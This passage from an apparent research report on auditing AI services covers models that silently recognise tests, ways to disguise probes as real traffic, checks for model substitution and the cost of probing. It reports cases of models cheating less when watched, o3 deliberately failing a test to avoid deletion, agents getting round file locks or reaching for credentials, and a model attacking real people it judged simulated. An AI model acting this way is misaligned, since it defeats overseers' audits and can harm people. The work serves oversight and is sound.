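A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In the UK AISI scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when the researchers asked directly, the Opus model was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use.

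The same pattern was stronger in the next release, Claude Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI results in which the model identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards, but its spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11 to 2.3 percent. Someone counting only those mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

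Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They find a direction in these numbers that separates prompts in which the model is told it is being tested from prompts in which it is told it has a real user. They then measure how far the activations for other prompts lie along that direction. This tool is called a linear probe and is unrelated to an auditor's probes. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to separate real test prompts from real user prompts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

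*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) extended the method to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It compared questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In every model, at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. However, the models rarely mentioned a test. Another model graded 3,000 replies from each and classified at least 93.9 percent as showing no sign of awareness.

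The internal signal also did not predict which replies would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, about what a random direction would give. Pushing the activations towards the "test" side did make the models mention tests more often, so the direction is related to the idea of a test. But benchmark questions also differ from WildChat requests in subject and style, and taking the best of many layers inflates the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model has concluded it is being tested.

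To check whether such methods can find silent awareness at all, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it believed it was in a test, and to leave that belief out of its reasoning. They used the symbol as the answer key and tried to predict it from the activations before it appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 readings from a tool that translates activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these did reliably better than chance. An auditor therefore cannot currently rule out silent awareness by looking inside the model, even with full access to it.

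Written reasoning may become a poorer guide too. Monitors of AI agents commonly read it along with the agents' actions. Drawing on the institute's tests of unreleased models, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

If a model often says that it is being tested, it may also have noticed in the replies where it doesn't say so. Anthropic withheld full results for this reason from one set of tests, which tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit crimes such as blackmail (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model often remarked that it was in a test, and the set consisted of many variants of three stories, so Anthropic expected the model to be aware in the other cases too. An auditor who writes hundreds of probes from one template also risks having the model recognize them without saying so.

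### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested, and the effect seems to vary by model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. peralice ran the task both unchanged and with an added first line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

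| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model barely changed, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. peralice calls the work tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task. The models were also told about the test, and a model that works it out for itself may behave differently. Fable 5.2 still exploited weak scoring in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark.

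Donnelly and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added remarks about testing to models' reasoning or removed them, and this changed how often the models acted covertly. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' awareness of being tested by changing their activations, and found effects that varied in size and direction between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted and removed remarks about testing in open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

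Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, suggest that the model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior, but they don't show how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used a judge model and tools for reading activations to look for cases in which this belief shaped a real choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

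A model's answers could be worse when it recognises a probe. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately failed the test. A model that mistakes real life for a simulation may also take less care. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test, and that in reruns it often reasoned that they were simulated. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model will pass every probe it recognises, or that it did not recognise a probe it failed.

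Better behaviour in tests does not prove that a model is hiding anything. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that some models may be giving researchers what they seem to want. They found that in one open model's activations, features linked to ratings differed more between monitored and unmonitored conversations than features linked to getting caught did. The motive makes little difference to an audit, because the probes overstate how well the model behaves either way.

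### How much of this applies to a short factual question

Short questions can be very easy to recognise as tests if they look like exam questions. Before its special training, Donnelly and colleagues' Qwen model wrote that it was facing a test question in 34.5 percent of its attempts at MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It did so for 7.5 percent of WildChat requests and 4 percent of prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow written instructions. These rates count only what the model wrote, so its true rate of recognition may be higher.

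After the training, the model put its symbol on 91 percent of the MMLU questions, 8 percent of the WildChat requests and fewer than 1 percent of the IFEval prompts. The gap between MMLU and WildChat comes partly from the training, which used benchmark questions as examples of tests and WildChat requests as examples of real use. The low figure for IFEval shows that the model can fail to recognize prompts that come from a benchmark.

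The wording of a single message can affect whether a model says it is being tested. Baek and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher and one in the style of an ordinary user, and attached programming questions to them. They asked several models whether they were in a test. The researcher's style raised the share of "test" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points. Models that reason in writing gave that answer 9 to 31 percentage points more often than versions that do not.

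The same models answered "test" 15 to 55 percent of the time even when their instructions stated that they were deployed. This guess was correct, since they were in an experiment, but the rate for messages in an ordinary style suggests that they would also mistake many real requests for tests.

Some of the probes described earlier would stand out in any conversation, because few people ask for a string of random digits, or for ten obscure numbers in one message, as some of Fang and colleagues' requests did. A new question in a user's ordinary words should be much harder to recognise as a probe than an MMLU question, which may have been in the model's training data. Researchers don't know how much harder, because they have mostly studied published benchmarks and agent tasks.

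Plain factual probes can also miss misbehaviour even when the model does not recognise them. A model that misbehaves when it has something to gain has no obvious reason to give a false boiling point, so it would pass either way. To reveal this kind of misbehaviour, a probe has to give the model a chance to gain by misbehaving. The models in the UK AISI study found such scenarios the most suspicious.

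### The arithmetic of recognition

If a model recognises a share r of the probes and behaves well on them, only the remaining 1 − r can reveal the fault. When a healthy model never fails a probe, the auditor needs

1/(1 − r)

times as many probes as before. When healthy models do fail some, and the fault is rare by comparison, the multiplier is roughly the square of this, because the number of probes then grows as 1/p² and recognition reduces the effective p. The table shows the effect for a fault that is active on 1 percent of requests, with q = 1, a 95 percent chance of detection and, in the last column, a 5 percent limit on false alarms.

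| Recognition rate (r) | 1/(1 − r) | Probes if a = 0 | Probes if a = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 299 | 2,700 |
| 5.7% | 1.06 | 317 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 598 | 9,900 |
| 90% | 10 | 2,995 | 226,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 29,956 | 22 million |

If the model recognizes 5.7 percent of probes, close to the rate for the Houston analysts, the auditor needs 6 percent more probes when a is zero. If it recognizes 99 percent, the auditor needs a hundred times as many, and with background failures the audit becomes impractical.

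A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the probes. After 3,000 passed probes, the upper limit on the fault rate is 0.1 percent if the model recognised none of them, 1 percent if it recognised 90 percent, and 10 percent if it recognised 99 percent.

These figures assume that recognition stops all misbehaviour. Suppose instead that a model still misbehaves on recognised probes, at a fraction k of its usual rate. The multiplier is then

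1/[1 − r(1 − k)]

In peralice's comparison, k was about 0.93 for Fable 5.1 and 0.21 for Fable 5.2. If the same ratios held for probes, an auditor whose probes were all obvious would need only 8 percent more of them for Fable 5.1 than if none were, and about five times as many for Fable 5.2. An auditor can therefore catch even a model that recognises every probe, as long as the model does not fully correct its behaviour.

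The formulas also assume that whether a model recognises each probe is a matter of chance. In practice, a model may recognise every multiple-choice question and no casually worded one. If an auditor uses equal numbers of each, r is 50 percent, but doubling the number of multiple-choice questions would not help. The auditor has to replace them with casually worded questions.

### Why making probes rare does not help

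When probes are rare, a model can detect nearly all of them and still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is a probe, and that the model flags 99 percent of probes but also 5 percent of real requests. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 probes and 49,995 real requests, so only about 0.2 percent of its flags are correct.

But the model, like a cheating provider, can act on its flags even when most of them are wrong. If it behaves well on everything it flags, it passes at least 99 of the 100 probes and can still misbehave on 95 percent of real requests. If probes were a hundred times rarer, only 0.002 percent of its flags would be correct, but it would still recognise 99 percent of the probes. A low recognition rate protects the audit, as does a high rate of false flags, which forces the model to behave well on many real requests too.

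The flags also undermine deterrence. Without them, each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a probe, so a model that weighs penalties would behave well on every request if the penalty were 20,000 times its gain from misbehaving once. Flagging raises the chance to about 1 in 500 for flagged requests and lowers it to about 1 in 950,000 for the rest, so the same penalty would deter the model only on the requests it had flagged.

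A detector this good would be far better than the models in EvalDetectBench. If the scores for tests and real requests follow bell curves of equal width, catching 99 percent of tests with 5 percent false flags corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998. At 0.89, the best AUROC that Li and colleagues measured, a model that wrongly flagged 5 percent of real requests would catch only about 54 percent of tests, and the auditor would need just over twice as many probes when a is zero. To catch 99 percent of tests, the model would have to flag about 72 percent of real requests, and so would behave well on those too.

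## How can probes be made to resemble real traffic?

An auditor can make probes resemble real traffic by building them from real requests and including the earlier messages, files and tools that normally accompany those requests. But the more closely a probe resembles a real request, the less likely the auditor is to know its answer in advance.

### What gives a probe away

| Clue | Example | Who can notice it |
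|---|---|---|
| Content | A request for a string of random digits | Provider and model |
| Format | Multiple-choice options, or an order to reply with one number | Provider and model |
| Missing surroundings | A coding question with no files or earlier messages | Provider and model |
| Repetition | The same wording from several accounts | Provider |
| Account history | A new account that sends only probes | Provider |
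| Timing | Requests that arrive exactly on the hour | Provider, and a model that can see the time |

Repetition, timing and account history are simple to fix without changing the answer key. The auditor uses each probe once and sends it at a random time from an account that also does ordinary work.

Content and format are harder to fix. Tian tested how well a provider could filter out probes by their text, using a simple classifier based on words and short runs of characters. The 407 probes included questions about the model's identity, requests for random output, and questions about knowledge and opinions. The classifier recognised 98 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary requests. It did worse on types of probe that were missing from its training data, catching 60 percent of identity questions and 4 percent of requests for random output, but it could learn a type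 from one example. Obscure factual questions like those of Fang and colleagues were the hardest to spot. The classifier caught none of them at first, and even after one example it caught only 40 percent.

### Why realism conflicts with a known answer

Most real requests, such as drafting a letter, giving advice about a quarrel or changing the user's own code, have no single right answer. Questions with one certain answer tend to come from exams and benchmarks, and they look like test questions. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 distinguish tests from real conversations, its reasoning often pointed to exam-style questions or to instructions to save code in a file called solution.py.

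GPT-5.2 misclassified some real conversations as tests, and these were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. An auditor can therefore send homework questions without looking unusual, but will learn only how the service handles homework.

### Hiding a checkable fact in an ordinary task

To cover more of the traffic, the auditor can put a question with a known answer inside a task that has none. Suppose the auditor wants to check simple reasoning with numbers. A bare probe would give a sum and ask for the result. A disguised one could come from the treasurer of a sports club:

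"can you write a short friendly reminder to Dana about her kit order? she had 7 hoodies at £23.40 and 4 caps at £11.75. members get 15% off hoodies but not caps, and she's already given me £60"

Nobody can predict the wording of the email, but it should ask for £126.23. The hoodies cost £139.23 after the discount and the caps cost £47, which makes £186.23, less the £60 already paid. A program can search the reply for £126.23. If the email asks for £119.18, the model has wrongly discounted the caps too.

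The answer key is still exact, but marking is less reliable. A healthy model might round the figure to £126 or leave it out for a friendlier tone, which raises the background failure rate, *a*. The auditor has to decide beforehand how to mark such replies, then measure *a* on a trusted copy.

The hidden question also has to suit the suspected fault. Many cheap models would get Dana's bill right, so an auditor checking whether a cheaper model has been substituted would hide a question about an obscure fact instead. To test honesty, the treasurer could ask the model to take the prices from an attached order form, but attach nothing. An honest model would point out that the form is missing. Real users forget attachments too, so the request does not look suspicious.

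Disguising probes this way can be worthwhile even if it weakens the answer key. When Tian embedded the probes in natural requests, the classifier's recognition rate fell from 98 to 46 percent. Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model on 10 percent of the requests it does not recognise as probes, healthy models never fail, and the disguise lowers sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.4. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the auditor needs 2,995 undisguised probes but only 138 disguised ones. The auditor also needs to vary the tasks, as well as the names and prices, or the provider will learn to recognise a repeated task such as writing reminder emails.

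Rewriting works less well for long conversations. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports an attempt to improve Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user while another model responds. The researchers measured the results by realism win rate, which is how often a judge model, shown one test and one real conversation, picks the test as more realistic. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the rate is 50 percent.

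Giving Petri a generator that imitated real users' messages raised the win rate of the opening message from 23 to 47 percent, but whole conversations did not improve. The judge still marked them down for harmful subject matter and for stories that developed too neatly.

### Adding real surroundings

For coding agents, the auditor can supply real files and tools. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions an application gives a model), tool definitions and code. They used it to set up programming tasks with a test that no legitimate fix could pass, and told the model not to alter the tests. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, and the judge described the material as "too clean" much less often.

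The correct answer stays the same after this change, because altering the tests is still plainly wrong. But real files are not enough to make an implausible scenario convincing. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero when only the library was added. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15 percent, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3 percent.

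Making probes more realistic can damage the answer key. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri draft four versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts, Petri revised them, and the copy chose the most realistic one. The win rate rose from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2 to 7 percent for the stronger Opus 4.8.

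The revised scenarios also strayed from what they were supposed to test, most of all with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms took the test's purpose into account only about 9 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 then appeared to misbehave less, but the more realistic versions had left out the situation that led to much of its earlier misbehaviour. In that situation, it found evidence of wrongdoing, had nobody to consult, and took drastic action such as emailing a regulator. An auditor who revises a probe for realism therefore has to check that the new version still gives the model the chance to fail.

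### Continuing a real session

A probe can also start from a record of real work. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 public records of programmers working with Claude Code and cut each at a natural break. Another model then wrote the user's messages and the tool results for up to three more exchanges, steering the session towards a situation with a required behaviour. In one situation, the tested model needed to edit a file but found it locked, and Lim and Neo checked whether it got round the lock.

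The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 42 percent, almost the same as the 43 percent for the real sessions they came from. Scenarios that Petri generated from scratch scored 29 percent. The comparison used only ten of the sessions, and the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model, so a stronger judge might detect more differences.

Three models got round the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, but they could have taken it for a mistake in the file's settings, so getting round it was not clearly a wrong answer. Lim and Neo therefore added a project rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got round the lock. Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions, which are much clearer failures because the rule prohibited it.

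In one situation, the model could misuse a colleague's login details, but it often never ran a command that would have revealed them, so those sessions tested nothing. This lowers sensitivity, so the auditor should record whether each probe presented the temptation.

An outside auditor could use this design on a live service. When a coding agent runs on the customer's computer, that computer sends the tool results to the model, so the auditor can control what the model receives.

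### OpenAI's simulated deployment

The most realistic test material is a real request with nothing added. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used such requests to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
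2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model count the known kinds, and use the rates as predictions.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four GPT-5 models. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who allowed their data to be used to improve models.

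To see whether the simulation looked like a test, the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the figure for simulated conversations as 5.1 percent, so GPT-5.2 had no more reason to suspect the simulation than real use. The results on ordinary tests also show that when tests have obvious clues, it is realistic for a detector to catch 99 percent of them while mislabelling about 5 percent of real conversations.

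The simulation's predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were useful but uneven. Across the GPT-5 releases, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better on average than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The team finalised the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results, but after updating the method following the model's release.

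The simulation's worst prediction was how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better guess.

To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 redo its own replies in real conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

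Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the tool results, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge compared real and simulated endings to the same session. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

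Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were right 63.9 percent of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate, versus 50 percent for guessing.

### What carries over to live probes

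Deployment simulation tests a model before release, but the real conversations it starts from can also be used to probe the live service. Many services receive the whole conversation with every request, so an auditor can send a real conversation up to a chosen message and have the live service write the next reply. This also avoids the simulation's largest source of error, because the reply comes from the production system.

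The simulation has no exact answer key, so a grading model judges each reply, and its mistakes raise the background failure rate or lower sensitivity. The auditor can grade replies from the service and a trusted copy the same way and compare the failure rates, but this takes many conversations if the fault is rare. OpenAI does not expect its own simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

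Using real conversations also raises a privacy problem, since the people who wrote them may not want them sent to another company. Public collections avoid this, but a provider can download the same collection and check incoming queries for matches. Auditors can avoid both problems by using requests from their own work, with names and private details changed.

### Natural prompts and a trusted copy

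If the auditor has a trusted copy of the model, ordinary prompts can serve as probes without a grader. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt once to the suspected service and 100 times to a copy of the advertised model on their own computer. They score every reply by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens appears, then work out where the service's reply ranks among the copy's replies:

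rank = (number of copy's replies with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model's ranks tend to bunch together. To measure this, the auditor puts the n ranks in order and calculates

1/(12n) + the sum, for i from 1 to n, of [(2i − 1)/(2n) − i-th rank]²

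A large value means the ranks are too uneven for an honest service to be a plausible explanation.

Zhu and colleagues tested open models with 2 to 11 billion parameters, using 100 WildChat prompts per audit and varying the substituted share from 0 to 100 percent. Averaged across those shares, the rank test detected copies stored at 4-bit precision 39 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 21 to 63 percent for model equality testing. Neither method detected 8-bit copies well. The rank test was better at finding hidden instructions that removed the model's safety limits, detecting them 86 to 90 percent of the time on average.

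The rank test is also less sensitive than model equality testing to trivial formatting differences. One seemingly honest service left out the space at the start of each reply. Model equality testing flagged it every time, while the rank test flagged it 19 percent of the time.

An audit requires 100 paid requests and 10,000 replies from the local copy. Generating the local replies is cheap for a small model but requires expensive hardware for a large one, and it is impossible if the developer has not released the weights. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether a provider could spot the audit, for instance by noticing a connection between the prompts.

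### Comparing a real session with the official service

For closed models, the official service can replace a local copy. LINEUP, Tian's audit of long conversations, does this by ranking each of a reseller's replies to a customer among official replies to the same conversation history.

The official replies need the same history because a model's style changes during a conversation. Tian found that a substitute that takes over a conversation from another model starts to write like that model. A text classifier recognised DeepSeek as a substitute for Claude Sonnet 97 percent of the time in DeepSeek's own conversations, but only 72 percent after a handover. For Claude Haiku, the figure fell from 87 to 54 percent.

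Resellers also have a financial reason to switch models late in a conversation. The customer resends the whole history at each turn, so the second half of an eight-turn conversation contains 79 percent of the text sent to the model. Switching after the fourth turn would save 52 to 61 percent of the bill.

A genuine model's answers also change during a conversation. When Tian used newly started conversations to set the threshold for a random-number audit, the audit wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28 percent of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them.

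LINEUP scores each reply by how much it resembles the advertised model's writing. With m official replies, the p-value for one turn is

[L + V × (T + 1)] / (m + 1)

where L is the number of official replies with a lower score than the reseller's, T is the number of ties, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. With four official replies, a reseller's reply that scores lowest gets a p-value between 0 and 0.2. If the auditor allows 5 percent false alarms, one such turn cannot detect more than a quarter of substitutions, so the auditor combines several turns.

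In Tian's main test on commercial models, a four-turn audit detected 81 percent of substitutions, with a false alarm rate of 5.6 percent. The audit takes 16 requests to the official service, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $0.12 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The reseller receives only the customer's ordinary messages. In tests with local models, the classifier that had recognised 98 percent of standard probes flagged none of the 320 audited turns.

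The auditor has to collect the official replies at about the same time as the reseller's. In an earlier run with a gap of two to four days, 3 of 24 honest sessions failed. The scoring method should also stay secret. In the local tests, a reseller that knew the method could generate eight replies with the substitute model and return the most convincing one, which cut detection from 90 to 78 percent.

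### When there is no trusted copy

Rank comparisons show whether two services behave alike, not whether either behaves well, so they cannot expose a dishonest model.

A customer checking a closed model on its developer's own service has no second source to compare replies with, unless another company also hosts the model. Saved replies from an earlier date are a poor substitute because legitimate updates also change the model's replies. Without a second source, the customer has to rely on checkable facts and required behaviours, hidden in ordinary tasks.

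### Measuring the disguise before using it

Before sending any probes, the auditor should mix them with real requests and check how well a strong classifier can tell the two apart. The real requests should match the probes in type and period, or the classifier may separate them by subject or date. The auditor should train the classifier on some of the probes and test it on new ones of the same type, because a provider may already have seen a few.

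The auditor then reports the classifier's two error rates: the share of probes it misses and the share of real requests it wrongly flags. Tian's result is in this form, with 98 percent of probes caught and 1 percent of real requests wrongly flagged. The share of probes caught estimates the recognition rate, r. Since a cheating provider can tolerate many false flags, it is sensible to report r at a false-flag rate of 5 or 10 percent as well as at 1 percent.

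Small samples can make probes seem better disguised than they are. By the rule of three, a classifier that catches none of 300 probes might still recognize up to 1 percent of probes in general. The set of real requests has to be larger. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of them, a set of 100 would produce only about one mistake, too few to estimate the rate, while a set of 5,000 would produce about 50.

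A realism win rate is easier to collect, but it can hide the fact that some probes are easy to detect. Suppose half of the probes are perfectly disguised and the other half are obvious. The judge is fooled half the time by the disguised probes and never by the obvious ones, so the win rate is 25 percent. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of real queries would catch about half of these probes. If every probe were equally well disguised and the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the win rate would be the same but the classifier would catch only about 8.5 percent. The auditor should therefore check each type of probe separately and discard the obvious ones.

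The judge's scores also need a baseline from real conversations. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests and tended to rate real conversations about harmful subjects as especially likely to be tests. A probe on such a subject could therefore score badly even if it is as realistic as the requests it imitates. Comparing real conversations with one another, as Lim and Neo did, shows how much of a low score is due to the judge.

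All of these measurements use the text of individual requests or conversations. Testing for clues in repetition, timing and account history would require running the classifier on complete accounts, some belonging to real users and some to the auditor. A developer has these records, but an outside auditor usually does not.

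## How often should probes be sent, and at what cost?

For faults that continue until someone finds them, an auditor should spend about as much on probes as the faults cost before they are found. In the main example below, this means about 1,830 short probes a day, which cost $18 in total. Each coding-agent task costs hundreds of times as much as a short probe, and an agent with live tools can do damage during a test.

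### What a probe costs

Query charges depend mainly on how much text the model reads and writes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cut them to almost nothing by sending single-token prompts and looking only at the start of each reply. With randomness at its lowest setting, a model usually gives the same reply every time, but for some prompts two tokens are almost tied and the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. The auditor finds five such prompts, collects 50 replies to each as a reference, then checks the service by sending each prompt three times.

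Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per service in the trial, where most services were cheap. At GPT-4.1's prices they would cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the best rival method that also uses only the text of replies, which was slightly less accurate. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these changes, redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

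This method suits changes that affect every request. A fault on 1 percent of requests would affect at least one of the 15 replies in only about one check in seven. The method also does not show whether a change is harmful, and a cheating provider could easily recognise single-token prompts.

| Check | Total cost | Cost per reply, question or task |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token prompts, 15 an hour for a year | $0.52 | $0.000004 |
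| API-TAIL, 200 requests | under $0.16 | under $0.0008 |
| KBF, 681 questions to Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.24 | $0.0004 |
| KBF, 538 questions to GPT-6 Astra | $0.67 | $0.0012 |
| LINEUP, 16 requests to the official Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.45 | $0.028 |
| MarginLab, 50 coding tasks | $100–150 | $2–3 |

The MarginLab figure is the developer's estimate of the tracker's daily cost at API prices, though the tracker ran on a $200-a-month subscription. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 4-point fall in the pass rate with 80 percent probability requires about 1,200 runs, which would cost $2,400 to $3,600. Chauvin and colleagues report that another project ran a benchmark on five services every day but stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

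Reference replies can cost more than the queries. To score 200 replies, *API-TAIL* runs a local copy of the advertised model for two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, scoring adds $0.07 to $0.27. The auditor may also need thousands of genuine replies to measure the background failure rate, *a*. *API-TAIL* recorded $29.92 in API charges for nearly 144,000 replies, or about $0.0002 each, so 3,000 short replies might cost $0.60. At LINEUP's price for a turn in a long conversation, 3,000 replies would cost $84.

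New questions are cheap if a model writes them. In May 2026, Fang and colleagues spent $7.07 producing and screening 3,696 questions for six leading models, or about $0.002 per question. At $30 an hour and five minutes per question, a person would cost $2.50 per question.

The auditor has to retire a question when the genuine model changes its answer. Fang and colleagues' questions stayed valid for all 16 models for seven weeks, but in the ninth week two models failed their own questions, one of them narrowly. An auditor who suspects cheating should also use each question only once with a given provider. Each probe then requires a new question, which can cost more to write than the query costs to send.

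Software can compare numbers for almost nothing, but extracting the answer from a free-text reply usually requires another model. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for this when they rephrased their questions in ordinary language and sent them one at a time. With the rephrased questions, they detected all ten substitutions they tried and had no false alarms in five tests of genuine models. At GPT-4.1-mini's prices, reading a 500-token reply and writing a 20-token verdict costs about $0.0002. A person paid $30 an hour who spends two minutes on each reply costs $1 per reply.

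False alarms can cost more than everything else. If healthy models fail 1 percent of 1,830 daily probes and an engineer spends $50 worth of time on each failure, the wasted time costs about $915 a day. A cumulative sum chart signals only when enough failures accumulate, and can limit false alarms to one per million probes, or one every 18 months at this rate. Even if each false alarm leads to a $5,000 investigation, the average cost is about $9 a day. A wrong accusation also harms an honest provider, which is why Fang and colleagues treat the false alarm rate as their most important safety measure.

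Creating a new short question, sending it to the model and grading the answer automatically costs roughly $0.003 in total. The main example assumes $0.01 to leave some margin.

### The best rate for a lasting fault

Suppose an average of θ faults start each day, and each does h dollars of harm a day until the auditor finds it. The auditor sends λ probes a day at random times. Each probe costs c dollars and has a chance s of revealing an active fault. If healthy models never fail, s is the misbehaviour rate times the sensitivity, pq.

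While a fault is active, probes reveal it at a rate of λs per day, so the mean delay is 1/(λs) days. The average daily cost of probes and harm together is

cλ + θh/(λs)

Sending more probes raises the spending, cλ, and lowers the expected harm, θh/(λs). The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to λ is zero, so that c = θh/(λ²s). Solving for λ gives the best rate:

λ* = √(θh/(cs))

At this rate, spending on probes equals the expected harm. Repair time does not affect the rate, because it adds the same harm however often probes are sent. The formula assumes that faults are rare enough not to overlap.

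The best rate is about 1,830 probes a day if there is one fault a month, each fault does $10,000 of harm a day until it is found, a probe costs c = $0.01, and s = 1 percent. At that rate, probes cost $18 a day and find a fault after 1.3 hours on average. The table shows how the result changes if s or c is ten times higher or lower.

| Case | Best number of probes a day | Spending a day | Mean delay |
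|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1,830 | $18 | 1.3 hours |
| s = 0.1% | 5,770 | $58 | 4.2 hours |
| s = 10% | 577 | $6 | 25 minutes |
| c = $0.10 | 577 | $58 | 4.2 hours |
| c = $0.001 | 5,770 | $6 | 25 minutes |

Because of the square root, a tenfold error in s or c changes the best rate only about threefold. Sending k times the best number of probes multiplies the total cost by (k + 1/k)/2, so an auditor who sends twice or half the best number pays 25 percent more than the minimum. An auditor who stays at 1,830 when s or c is wrong by a factor of ten pays 74 percent more.

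Probing too little costs more than probing too much. If s is really 10 percent, an auditor who sends 1,830 probes wastes about $9 a day. If s is really 0.1 percent, the same auditor loses about $85 a day, mostly in harm from faults that run longer. An auditor who is unsure of s should therefore average 1/s instead of s. If 0.1, 1 and 10 percent are equally likely, the average of 1/s is 370, and the best rate is about 3,500 probes a day.

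### When the simple formula needs changing

If healthy models sometimes fail, the auditor needs more than one failure before raising an alarm. The formula still works with 1/s replaced by D, the average number of probes between the start of the fault and the alarm:

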